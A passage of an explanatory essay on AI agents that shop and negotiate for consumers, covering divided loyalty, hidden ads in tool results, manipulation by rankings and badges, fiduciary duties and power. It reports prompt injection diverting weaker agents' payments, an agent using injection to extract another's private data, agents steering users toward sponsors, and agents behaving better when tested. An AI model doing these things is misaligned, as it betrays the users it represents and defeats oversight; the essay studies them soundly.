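A loyal agent could instead ask for a price without revealing who wants the seat or why. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners would not raise their prices. They add that sellers who know more about buyers can match products to them better, although this does not determine who benefits. But some agents cannot keep a secret, such as the buyers' agents that revealed their budgets to sellers.

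New Jersey and Connecticut, like Maryland, have recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices, according to Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). The FTC has taken a milder approach, asking for comments on a draft policy in August 2026. Its chairman said that it has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but warned that businesses may be breaking the law if they do not tell customers how they use personal data to set a price, as Novak (2026) reports in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*. Such a notice would not help customers whose AI agent reads it but does not tell them about it.

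### Platform agents and independent agents

The risk of divided loyalty is most obvious when the shop supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that such an agent can fail its user even without deliberate bias towards any seller, because it may leave out offers on other platforms. It also makes customers more dependent on the platform, and they have few ways to inspect how the agent works.

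The platform has to weigh the profit from steering customers against the risk of losing those who doubt that the agent serves their interests. It could save computing costs by letting customers bring their own agents, but it would learn less about those customers and have fewer chances to influence what they buy.

An agent from another company avoids the shop's conflict of interest but may have a different one. Few people will build their own models, so most will use an agent from a business that could also sell advertising or take commissions.

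Even an agent whose provider takes no money from sellers may pick up advertisements from the tools it uses. Many agents reach outside services, such as price comparison tools, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) checked 101,363 publicly accessible services of this kind in November 2026. They found signs of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 returned advertisements when the researchers queried them.

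Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had a label such as "sponsored", and almost two thirds of the links hid their destination. A widely used ad-blocking list matched 4.5% of the links. Most of the advertisements whose source the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which pay the service a commission if someone buys. The service might have suggested the same products without the commission, so the links do not prove that it gave worse advice. The count may understate the problem, because a few popular services could reach many users and the researchers could not check services that require a login.

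### Position, labels and wording

Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to resist the tricks that shops use on people. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that agents only partly resisted them. The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and told each agent to choose one that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and recorded nearly 4,000 choices by each of three models.

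The table shows how much a single change would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product with an advertising label but much more likely to choose one with the shop's own recommendation badge. A shop could therefore steer other companies' agents by deciding which products get the badge.

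Position also had a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving its price, though the effect was much smaller for Gemini. In all three models, the advantage of the top row outweighed the disadvantage of the "sponsored" label, so a seller could still gain by paying for a better position. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and giving them a plain text list instead of a web page did not eliminate it.

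The researchers then had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

People also favour products at the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers. The agents had no information about what the user wanted, which probably made them rely more on badges. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, they relied less on badges.

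*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favour well-known brands, but that a less famous brand can overcome this by using authoritative language, including invented clinical evidence. Such language had about the same effect as raising the product's rating by 0.17 points. Each brand therefore has a reason to use it, but when every brand did, the model went back to recommending the well-known one.

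Sellers and platforms can exploit these habits without conspiring. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform that adjusts its rankings and sellers that adjust their listings. Each learns by trial and error that exploiting the agent's biases is profitable.

### First offers and false claims

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had to find a business and talk to it before buying. In this simulated market from Microsoft, up to 100 customers' agents dealt with up to 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wanted certain items, such as a particular Mexican dish, and certain features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find the business that offered all of them at the lowest price.

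With a search tool that returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, the agents did worse when they had more options. Returning 100 businesses instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so their ability to compare many shops in seconds was of little use.

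One reason may be that the agents tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. This rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for charging less, though it does no harm if the later offers are no better.

The researchers also had businesses add false claims to their descriptions, such as awards they had not won, invented reviews and warnings about competitors. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. False awards and reviews worked well on two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

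Prompt injection goes further by placing text where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against its principal. This is possible because a language model receives both its user's instructions and a seller's description as text, and can mistake the description for instructions. In these tests, prompt injection rarely had much effect on the strongest models, but it often diverted all of the weaker models' payments to the dishonest business. People with cheaper agents may therefore face a greater risk of fraud as well as worse bargaining.

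All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be harder for sellers to manipulate. But a more capable model does not necessarily serve its user's interests better. The five models in the e-book study were newer than those in the mock shop, and all of them persuaded people on a sponsor's behalf when told to.

### Loyalty to the user and honesty to the other side

A human representative generally has to put the client's interests first, but must not lie to the other side. For example, an estate agent should keep the seller's lowest acceptable price secret, but should not tell a buyer that a leaking roof is sound.

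In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers strike this balance. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without running over the other side. According to 凤凰网's summary of the newspaper's report, *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

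A signed document could help settle a dispute over whether an agent exceeded its authority. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that no one can specify in advance every situation an agent might face.

Anthropic is also considering how wary an agent should be of the agent it is negotiating with. Too much suspicion could prevent good deals, but some is justified. 凤凰网 reports that in one negotiation from the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an agent used prompt injection to try to extract private information from the other.

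An agent can also let its user down by being too considerate of others. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book market, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book. Some users might approve, but others would expect their agent to get them the best book it could. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, asks who sets the rules for such agents. If one company's models represent both sides, that company has considerable influence over how hard each side bargains.

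### A legal duty and disclosure of payments

The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that AI agents should have the same fiduciary duties as human agents, meaning they must act in the client's interest. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, regardless of what its developer might earn from another airline.

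An agent's loyalty is especially important because the user may have to honour the deals it makes. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, a price an agent negotiates is as binding as one the user negotiated in person.

A duty of loyalty would be easiest to enforce if an agent chose a $1,300 flight over an equivalent $600 one and hid the commission. If the more expensive flight left at a better time, a court would have to decide which flight the traveller would have preferred, and the traveller might never have stated a preference to the agent.

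The duty would also have to cover steering that nobody planned. Britain's competition regulator, quoted in Futurism, warns that agents may be more likely to manipulate people if they are designed to increase sales or serve other commercial aims. It has also found that algorithms can increase the risk of manipulation without an explicit decision by the company behind them.

Another approach is to disclose payments. The FTC already requires advertising to be disclosed clearly and conspicuously, and EU law requires online platforms to show who is behind an advertisement and why the user sees it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that when an advertisement reaches an agent through a tool, whether the user sees the label depends on whether the agent's model passes it on. They propose that tools attach a standard note to each paid item that names the advertiser, explains why the item was selected,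 and states the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software could then display the note regardless of what the model wrote. This would make payments harder to hide, but the e-book study suggests that many people would follow the recommendation anyway.

### Why one user rarely catches a disloyal agent

The easiest check is to ask the agent for a neutral comparison table before it recommends anything. When Maier and colleagues did this, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time instead of 46.9%. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. But the models were given only two flights to compare. In a real search, an agent that favors sponsors could leave the cheapest flight out of the table.

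Users could also look for the product elsewhere or ask another company's agent. This would expose a bad price, but it takes some of the effort the agent was meant to save. The second agent might also earn a commission from the same seller.

Checking for false statements won't catch every kind of steering. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still lead the user towards something a company wants to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent can also steer through the questions it asks. For example, if an agent asks a phone buyer about the camera but never about the battery, an honest answer may lead to the phone with the best camera and the highest commission.

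A user can also learn very little about an agent's loyalty from a single purchase. Suppose an honest agent would choose a certain brand 20% of the time and a disloyal one would choose it 30% of the time. Even a user who knew the honest rate would need about 140 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one purchase a week, that would take almost three years. Most users do not know the honest rate, and the people in Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker agent represented them.

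A consumer organisation could make 140 test requests in a day, varying one detail at a time. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes a joint project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to develop agents that are "loyal by design". Consumer Reports also plans to test benchmarks that measure an AI system's loyalty to its user. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each agent that shows how strongly it responds to price, position and badges.

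Testers would need access to the same agent that customers use, since a provider could make the agent behave better whenever it detected a test. They would also need to repeat the tests after every update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

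## The dispute over who gains power

An AI agent that acts in its user's interest can save the user money and still leave the companies and public bodies it deals with as powerful as before. Writers disagree about whether agents will change that balance of power, partly because they expect companies to respond in different ways. Some expect companies to compete harder for well-informed customers, while others expect them to block the agents or buy better ones of their own.

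### Agents in place of time and expertise

Page thinks AI will make it harder for firms to exploit what their customers don't know or don't have time to check. One of his examples is a shop that adds fees on the payment page, when customers have already spent so long on the purchase that they may pay rather than start again. An agent could look for an honest shop instead, since starting again takes it almost no time.

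*The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Collison calls companies "the original superintelligence", since a firm can spread the effort of careful thinking over all its customers. He expects agents to reward good products most of all, because a company would gain more by improving its product if every buyer did ten hours of research. Early evidence is less encouraging. ProMarket describes an experiment in which Amit Zac and Michal Gal found that chatbots sent shoppers to established brands at higher prices, without a clear gain in quality.

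Collison is also unsure who would end up with the money, because some careless customers now subsidize others. Suppose a streaming service costs $800 a month to run and breaks even by charging 100 subscribers $8 each. Twenty of them have forgotten that they subscribe. If their agents cancel, the service must charge the other 80 people $10 to keep breaking even. The forgetful customers save a total of $160 a month, the others pay $160 more, and the company loses nothing. The savings can come out of a firm's profit only if the firm was profiting from forgetfulness.

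Agents may also fail to make firms compete. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which an accurate assistant recommends the two best products and the shopper picks one. Some shoppers end up worse off, even though their best option is on the list and has become cheaper. As an invented example, suppose a washing machine is worth $900 to a shopper and costs $600, a gain of $300. With the assistant, its price falls to $580, but the list also includes a $400 machine worth $650 to the shopper. The shopper buys the second machine because its low price stands out, and gains only $250. An agent that chose for the shopper would avoid this mistake, but in the model, whether shoppers gain overall also depends on which products the platform sells.

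O'Neil (2026), in *AI will rip off consumers unless they fight back*, expects companies to use AI to find the most that each person will pay. She compares them to her great-uncle, who drove around in snowstorms offering help to stranded people and charged as much as he could get. Even an excellent AI agent would be of little use to a buyer with only one seller available, like a stranded person with only one truck in sight.

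The most serious objection concerns the price of AI. In *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, Hoffman argues that customers can afford to fight companies over refunds only because AI firms sell computing below its long-run cost to attract users. Hoffman expects that when prices rise, companies will keep paying because they handle disputes in bulk, while customers will spend their money on other things. Free models weaken this argument, because a household with a powerful enough computer can keep using a downloaded model whatever AI firms charge. The downloadable model that bargained about as well as some expensive rivals is one example. Complaints will therefore probably stay cheap to write. Hoffman also worries that, whatever the price of AI, both sides may put more and more effort into fighting over what a contract means by "timely" or "reasonable", with nobody better off.

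### Better agents for those who can pay

If agents supply expertise, people with better agents get more of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting inequality into differences in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. One of the four researchers works for Google DeepMind, which develops AI models.

Availability means whether someone can use an agent at all. Even if an agent is on sale in their country, they may not be able to afford it, it may not support their language, or they may not know how to give it a task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people without the money or skills to use agents may miss the gains in education and employment.

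Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and access to tools. Sharp and colleagues think intelligence and access to tools matter most for inequality. An agent without tools can only advise, so a cheap agent might write as good a complaint as an expensive one but be unable to log in and send it.

Quantity is the number of agents someone can run at once. Several weak agents can sometimes do better than one strong agent, especially if they work in different ways, but adding near-identical copies soon brings little benefit.

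Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from earlier digital divides because an agent is a delegate rather than a tool. Someone with a slow internet connection in 2005 waited longer for a shop's page to load, whereas a weak agent may negotiate directly with a stronger one and lose its user money. Running many agents is also more like directing a workforce than owning a better computer.

The contrast holds for technology, but this kind of inequality is much older than AI. As Sharp and colleagues acknowledge, rich people and companies have always hired lawyers and brokers to act against people who could not afford them. If a cheap agent is nearly as good as an expensive one, agents could narrow that gap. The scale is newer, because no company can hire 10,000 lawyers for a week, but it might well run 10,000 agents. Few households have 10,000 tasks to give them, so running many agents mainly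 benefits institutions and well-funded campaigns, which could flood a public consultation with submissions.

The best reason to doubt this account is that the price of running a model keeps falling. Extra computing may also bring diminishing gains, so a basic agent may be good enough for most purposes. Sharp and colleagues allow for this, but expect inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. The bargaining experiments partly support both sides, since weak agents cost their users money but some cheap ones did very well. Nobody has yet systematically compared free and premium agents in everyday use, which is one of the measurements Sharp and colleagues call for.

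Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) grant in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that stronger agents may beat weaker ones, but say it is an open question whether this is worse than existing inequalities, such as the power that platforms have over all their users. Someone with a basic agent could gain power relative to the platform and still fall behind a richer neighbour. Which matters more depends on the contest, because one person's refund takes nothing from the neighbour, while a flat or job that both want can go to only one of them.

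### Profits that depend on opacity

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks shops will not let most of this happen. In *Agents vs ecommerce*, Doctorow (2026) objects to any plan that works only if everyone else sets aside their own interests. He made the same objection in 2001 to the Semantic Web, a scheme for describing web pages in standard terms that software could read. Online shops profit from hidden fees, personalised prices and deals that keep prices high across the market. These practices work only while customers can't easily compare what they will pay, so a shop that uses them has a strong reason to block comparison software. He adds that many of these practices are already illegal, but that firms find it cheaper to pay the fines than to stop.

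Amazon's blocking of Comet and Muse fits this prediction, though Amazon cites security as a reason. Doctorow goes too far when he attributes all the growth in the largest firms' profits to such tactics, since many of those firms have also sold more. He also argues that agents are unreliable because each one added to a team can fail. If a task requires five agents to succeed, and each does so 98% of the time, the task will succeed only about 90% of the time. But Pattison and colleagues judge that the main obstacles are no longer technical, and the people who recovered money with Muse did not need it to be perfect.

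A shop with low prices and no hidden fees, however, gains when customers can compare, and Shopify welcomed Muse. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild expects today's agents, which click through pages made for people, to be replaced by agents that communicate directly with companies' agents. But he warns that large platforms could restrict this communication and so keep a disproportionate share of the gains. Doctorow's argument is therefore stronger for dominant platforms than for small shops that need customers.

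### Who sets the terms

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) argue in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that how the gains are divided depends on who controls the terms under which agents operate. They think shoppers, workers and voters should all have a say.

Their clearest example comes from a study by researchers at Oxford and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange of 258 people who drove for Uber in Britain and made over 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. After Uber switched to a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%, which on a £20 fare moves 80p from the driver to the company. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and a comparison of before and after can't prove that the algorithm caused the change.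 But the example shows a limit on what any agent can do. A driver's agent would have nobody to bargain with, because Uber's system sets both the fare and the driver's pay, and the driver and passenger each see only one of the two.

The law can be applied to such a system. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software helped landlords set rents, and treated it as a party to their coordination. A proposed settlement from November 2025 would bar RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current private data. Candelon and colleagues connect this case to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's observation that people could bear market prices because nobody in particular had set them. When software sets a price, its victims have somebody to blame and perhaps to sue. Inside a company, though, a series of reasonable decisions can leave nobody responsible, so Candelon and colleagues want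 a named person to answer for what the system does.

This account is hard to disagree with, partly because it doesn't predict who will win the fight over the rules. Large companies can pay for lobbyists as well as agents. Rules can also be short-lived. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule, which was meant to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up, and Hoffman doubts that any federal rule can survive repeated changes of government. For some harms, there may be no one a rule could hold responsible. Cowen expects suppliers' agents to try to collude on prices, possibly without the merchants intending it, in ways that will be hard to detect legally. Since collusion tends to break down, he expects some prices to rise for a while and then drop suddenly.

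### When people cannot leave

A customer who dislikes a shop's terms can often go elsewhere, and an AI agent makes leaving easier, which limits the shop's power. A state can fine, arrest or deport people, and few of them can simply choose another government.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six authoritarian uses of AI. It distinguishes a government's "coercive capacity", the extent to which the executive controls the use of force, from the erosion of accountability, the weakening of oversight. Better tools for citizens don't reduce coercive capacity, but they can slow the erosion of accountability by helping people document what officials do and take them to court. However, an AI-written appeal against a refused benefit works only because a tribunal can order the agency to pay. If the agency ignores the tribunal, a better appeal won't help. The agency also keeps the official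 record, so the citizen's AI agent usually has to ask it for the evidence needed to challenge the agency's decision.

Krier is more hopeful in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, but he runs into the same problem. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines AI agents bargaining over everything from traffic to pollution, which could replace many government rules. But he accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it. A deal between a citizen's agent and the police would need somebody to enforce it against the police.

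States have depended on people in ways that limited their power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government can't do too much harm to the population they come from. The threat of mass protest also limits what a government can do. AI could weaken all of these checks if it took over much of surveillance and the use of force, or predicted unrest early enough for a government to stop it. This is a forecast, but if it is right, giving every citizen an excellent agent would not replace those checks.

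In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for tracking US immigration officers, from its App Store after the Justice Department told the company that the app put officers at risk. The app had no website or Android version (Tsai 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*), so the government had to persuade only one company to stop new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, but they would get no updates and could not move it to a new phone.

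The dispute over Eyes Up, an app that archives the officers' activity, ended differently. A judge found that the government's demands to remove the app had probably violated the creator's right to free speech, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). In November 2026 the government agreed to a settlement that made the judge's order permanent and stopped it from pressing Apple and Meta to remove the app, as The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports. This outcome depended on one part of the state restraining another, and on the government accepting the result, rather than on better software.

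Companies' market power can also add to the power of the state. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies' tracking data can help identify people for immigration enforcement. An agent that reads someone's messages and plans their journeys would hold far more personal data, so an agent that gives a person more power in dealing with a shop could also expose them to the police. Kapoor and colleagues propose running agents on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, which would leave the provider with less data to hand over.

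### Pooling data and bargaining power

An internet provider has little to fear from one customer who threatens to leave. If 10,000 customers who each pay $60 a month threaten to leave together, the provider could lose $7.2 million a year. A collective agent could organise that threat and compare what all its members pay. This would reduce the information gap between customers and the provider and give individuals some of the advantages of repeated bargaining.

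Krier suggests that the AI agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. He also proposes a club for homeowners dealing with a developer, in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept and software turns the figures into a single offer. He thinks owners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price.

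An owner can sometimes gain by overstating the lowest price they would accept. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $100,000 in total. The club asks the developer to pay each owner the highest of the three figures. The first owner gains nothing by claiming $15,000. But if the third claims $33,000, the total rises from $90,000 to $99,000, the developer still accepts, and each owner gets $3,000 more. If owners exaggerate too far, the deal fails. A different pricing rule might prevent this, but the club would have to find one that its members trusted.

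People have already pooled data with some success. The volunteers who compared their Instacart prices found that one Washington shop was charging four prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79, and Instacart soon ended the price tests. The Uber drivers exposed a similar imbalance, but Candelon and colleagues report no change in the drivers' pay. Both projects relied on researchers and non-profits, and neither group bargained through a shared agent.

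A collective also takes effort to organise and has to keep its members' data safe. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses people whose writing trains AI models. It compares collective action to the struggle for labour rights and warns that companies will take advantage as soon as the organisation weakens.

The law may be a larger obstacle. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that people who bargain together over their data may fear breaking competition law. The fear is understandable, since a buyers' agent that collects private information from all its members and recommends one price would resemble RealPage's software, except that it would serve customers instead of landlords. The paper asks regulators to state publicly that such groups are legal, and proposes data trusts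 with state support.

### Publicly funded agents

A government could instead give everyone an agent or pay for access to a private one. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. This would reduce the inequality between people who can and can't afford a good agent. It would not make Amazon let the agent use its site, or stop a company from responding with a stronger agent.

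The cost depends on how good the agent has to be. At a hypothetical price of $20 a year each, agents for the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet would cost $700 million a year. Hoffman suggests the cheaper option of subsidising computing for legal aid groups, university law clinics and state consumer protection, though he considers it politically unlikely. Sharp and colleagues warn that if everyone comes to depend on a single provider, this could weaken competition and leave people less equal than before.

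No country in these proposals has yet given its citizens a general agent that bargains for them. Sharp and colleagues cite Taiwan's digital public services as an encouraging example, but say governments have a mixed record with such services. California's deletion platform comes close for a single task, and it has some force because the law requires data brokers to respond.

A public agent has a conflict of interest when its user's opponent is the government. This need not rule out public agents, since states already pay lawyers to defend people they prosecute. But the agent would need similar independence, with funding that a minister could not cut in retaliation and records that the police could not search at will.

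### Duties on institutions

A law that makes subscriptions easy to cancel helps people who have no AI agent, because it removes the work an agent would do. Such laws reduce the inequality in the effort each case takes. Other laws could reduce a company's control over the channel the two sides use to deal with each other.

Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an agent. The agent would have to identify itself, and the service would have to disclose how it treats agents. The service could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, such as fraud or an overloaded server, and only by the least restrictive means. Losing advertising revenue might not be a good enough reason, since people may already use ad blockers. Agents could still be expensive for platforms, which told the researchers that an agent answering one question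 may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a bill on agents' access to platforms, but Congress has not yet made such access a right.

Hoffman would rather have states measure the friction that companies create. He proposes a state agency to certify that a company keeps telephone waits short, gives reasons for refusals and makes cancelling no harder than signing up. The agency would not judge whether a refusal was correct, so a company that quickly and politely refused nearly every claim could still pass. To limit that risk, he also wants insurers to publish detailed data on refusals and appeals. He models the agency on kosher certification. By industry estimates, more than half the kosher market was fraudulent around 1900, while one certifier now covers about a million products. But kosher buyers care a great deal about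 the label, whereas broadband customers may not check a company's friction rating before they sign up, though their AI agents could check it for them.

Lawmakers have tried direct duties more than the other remedies. California, New York and three other states have click-to-cancel laws. Groundwork Collaborative (2026) counts at least 40 bills on personalised pricing in 24 states since the start of the year, though a bill may not become law or be enforced. British regulators issued a joint statement in October 2026 on how existing law applies to personal agents, according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*. Companies pay to comply and may pass the cost on to customers, while taxpayers fund the inspectors.

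Duties are hardest to impose on the institutions that use force. California could require data brokers in other states to delete its residents' records, but when it required federal immigration officers to show their faces, a federal judge stopped it from enforcing the law against them.
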